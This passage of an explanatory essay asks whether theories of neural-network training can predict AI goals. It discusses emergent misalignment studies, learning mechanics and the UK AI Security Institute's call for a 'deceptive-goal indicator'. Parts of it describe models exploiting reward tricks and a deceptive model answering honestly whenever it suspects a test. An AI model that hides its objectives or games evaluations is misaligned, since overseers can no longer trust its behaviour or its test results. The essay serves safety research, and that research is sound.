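Small-network theory does support one of Mallen and Shlegeris's arguments, that a kludge has no ready-made motivation for a new kind of task, so each new training environment strengthens general motivations that already work there. Varied training likewise favoured the shared pathway in the routing task and the induction head in the copying task, while too little variety favoured the specialised solutions. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly allow that training on only a handful of reward functions might leave a model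 with a separate motivation for each. But using simplified Muon removed the shared pathway's advantage, so whether the argument holds may depend on the optimiser.

Real training also stops short of the optimum. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some tricks that would have earned more reward. Such tricks can stay rare for the same reason the two-action agent learned slowly when it seldom tried the rewarded action. A model punished early for a crude trick might never discover a subtle version that works. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if training often depends on its history in this way, their model will not be very useful.

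A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), describes a larger omission. A model's motivations may change as it reflects on them, or as copies of it share memories and influence one another during deployment. Reflection might even be the main cause of its motivations. No theory of gradient descent on a fixed task covers either process.

### Narrow bad advice, broad misalignment

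The nearest thing to an experimental test began with a 2025 study by Jan Betley and others, who fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave almost none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a security class. A survey registered in advance had found that experts did not predict the effect.

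A small change to a model can produce emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by training small add-on matrices in nine layers. Each matrix had rank one, so it could change a layer's output only along one direction. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that different harmful data sets changed the weights in similar directions.

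At least two solutions fit training data that contain only bad medical advice. The narrow one gives bad advice about medicine, and the general one gives harmful answers about everything. In a later study, Turner, Soligo and others compared them. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other topics. The general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower training loss for the same size of change to the model. It was also more stable, because random disturbances to the added weights raised its loss by less. The direction corresponding to the general solution also had more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made it important.

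These measurements resemble quantities used in small-network theory. Varma and colleagues also defined efficiency by the size of the weights a circuit needs, and robustness to disturbance is related to the room around a solution that the learning coefficient measures. But they explained the outcome after the general solution was already known to win, and they had to train both solutions before comparing them.

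A forward prediction would have to use the pretrained model alone. The two-weight linear model from earlier suggests how this might work. Suppose the pretrained model has an internal signal of strength 3 for harmful answers in general and one of strength 1 for harmful medical answers. Fine-tuning adjusts a weight on each until 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.3, 0.1). With these weights, the output on other topics is still 0.9, even though only the first signal is active there. The narrow solution, (0, 1), also fits, but its sum of squares is ten times as large.

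This toy calculation leaves out almost everything about a real model, but it would make the explanation testable. Researchers could measure the two strengths before fine-tuning, forecast how far the bad behaviour will spread, and check the forecast on untried data sets. A good test would include cases where the narrow signal is stronger.

Two papers from 2026 suggest what such a test would have to control. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and topic. None improved behaviour on other topics without also raising the training loss. This is consistent with the general solution being the efficient way to fit the data, although the result covers only one combination. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined why studies disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment.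 Much of the disagreement came from the tests, because longer test prompts substantially changed the amount of misalignment measured, so a theory could pass or fail such a test because of prompt length.

### The case for a general theory

Simon and colleagues argue that theories of training are growing into a general science, which they call learning mechanics. Its researchers would derive quantitative predictions from first principles and test them by experiment, as in the branches of physics it is named after. Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because researchers know the exact update rule and can record every weight and gradient, a more complete view of their subject than most scientists have.

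Simon and colleagues' best practical example concerns the learning rate. With the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Theorists found a different scaling, called μP, that keeps the best rate almost constant, so engineers can tune the rate on a small network and use it for a large one. This works without a complete theory of either network. Simon and colleagues expect more partial theories of this kind long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

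They mostly want to predict coarse averages, and they accept that the theory will leave out detail. They even expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. This is a problem for anyone hoping to extend the results on modular addition, because the tasks whose mechanisms we know best are small and handcrafted. The theory that eventually works for language models may differ from the one that explains these tasks.

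Averages are also of limited use for predicting goals, because a model that behaves badly on one input in a million has almost the same average loss as one that never does. When some random seeds lead to one rule and others to another, learning mechanics would have to predict the probability of each rule, which is harder than predicting an average loss.

Critics doubt that the programme justifies its confident title. Most of its results explain things that engineers had already observed, and toy models can give much of the reasoning behind μP. The programme is also not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, a task Simon and colleagues leave to mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, so by their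 own account learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from goals.

### Can a low-level theory say anything about deception?

A serious objection to predicting a language model's goals this way is that theories of inductive bias deal with properties like weight size and polynomial degree, while deception describes what a system does across many situations. No one knows how to write deception as a function of the weights. Theorists can't yet derive the frequencies in an embedding, so they seem a long way from deriving a motive.

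Belrose and Pope would also object to making goals the target of prediction. In their view, a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour, so there is no separate "inner goal" for a theory to find. This makes the task somewhat easier, because the theorist can predict behaviour in new situations without referring to goals. The problem remains, though, because two models can still behave alike in training and differently afterwards.

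The best reply comes from the fine-tuning experiments. Turner, Soligo and others needed two solutions to the same training problem, a behavioural test that separated them, and low-level measurements of each, but no formula for misalignment. Broad misalignment is about as high-level a trait as deception, yet a few directions in the weights were enough to produce it. Researchers can therefore use a theory of training to learn something about a high-level trait when interpretability work supplies the candidate solutions, much as Jarvis and colleagues could use their theory to choose between two gated networks already identified.

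The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, asks for this kind of work in its research agenda *Learning Theory*. It wants researchers to find a few large-scale variables that describe training, and equations for those variables that predict the outcome of a run. Researchers could then map which initialisation scales, learning rates and data orders lead to which kind of solution, as a phase diagram maps the temperatures and pressures at which water freezes or boils. The institute also asks which optimisers and architectures favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and whether early training fixes some traits permanently.

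Its most specific request is for a "deceptive-goal indicator", a measurable statistic that would rise when a model is hiding an objective different from the one it was trained on. Researchers could then ask at what model size the indicator jumps, and whether they can forecast the jump from smaller models. The institute says it knows of no earlier work on this question, on the large-scale variables, or on extending those variables to reinforcement learning. It also describes most current explanations of failures outside the training distribution as after-the-fact stories. A more modest request is for the simplest toy setting in which a given failure is the most likely outcome of training. The copying task of Kawata and colleagues, with its positional shortcut, already comes close to that for one kind of failure.

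Even comparing two known solutions would be harder for deception than it was for bad advice. A few questions about other topics are enough to tell a narrow bad-advice solution from a general one, but a capable deceptive model would answer such questions as an honest model would whenever it suspected a test. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training could likewise improve a model's test results without changing its motivations, and calls for tools to separate competing explanations of the same behaviour. Researchers could train a deceptive model on purpose, as they did with the narrow solution, and compare it with an honest one from the same pretrained weights. They would then have to show that the deliberately trained model resembles one that became deceptive without anyone intending it.
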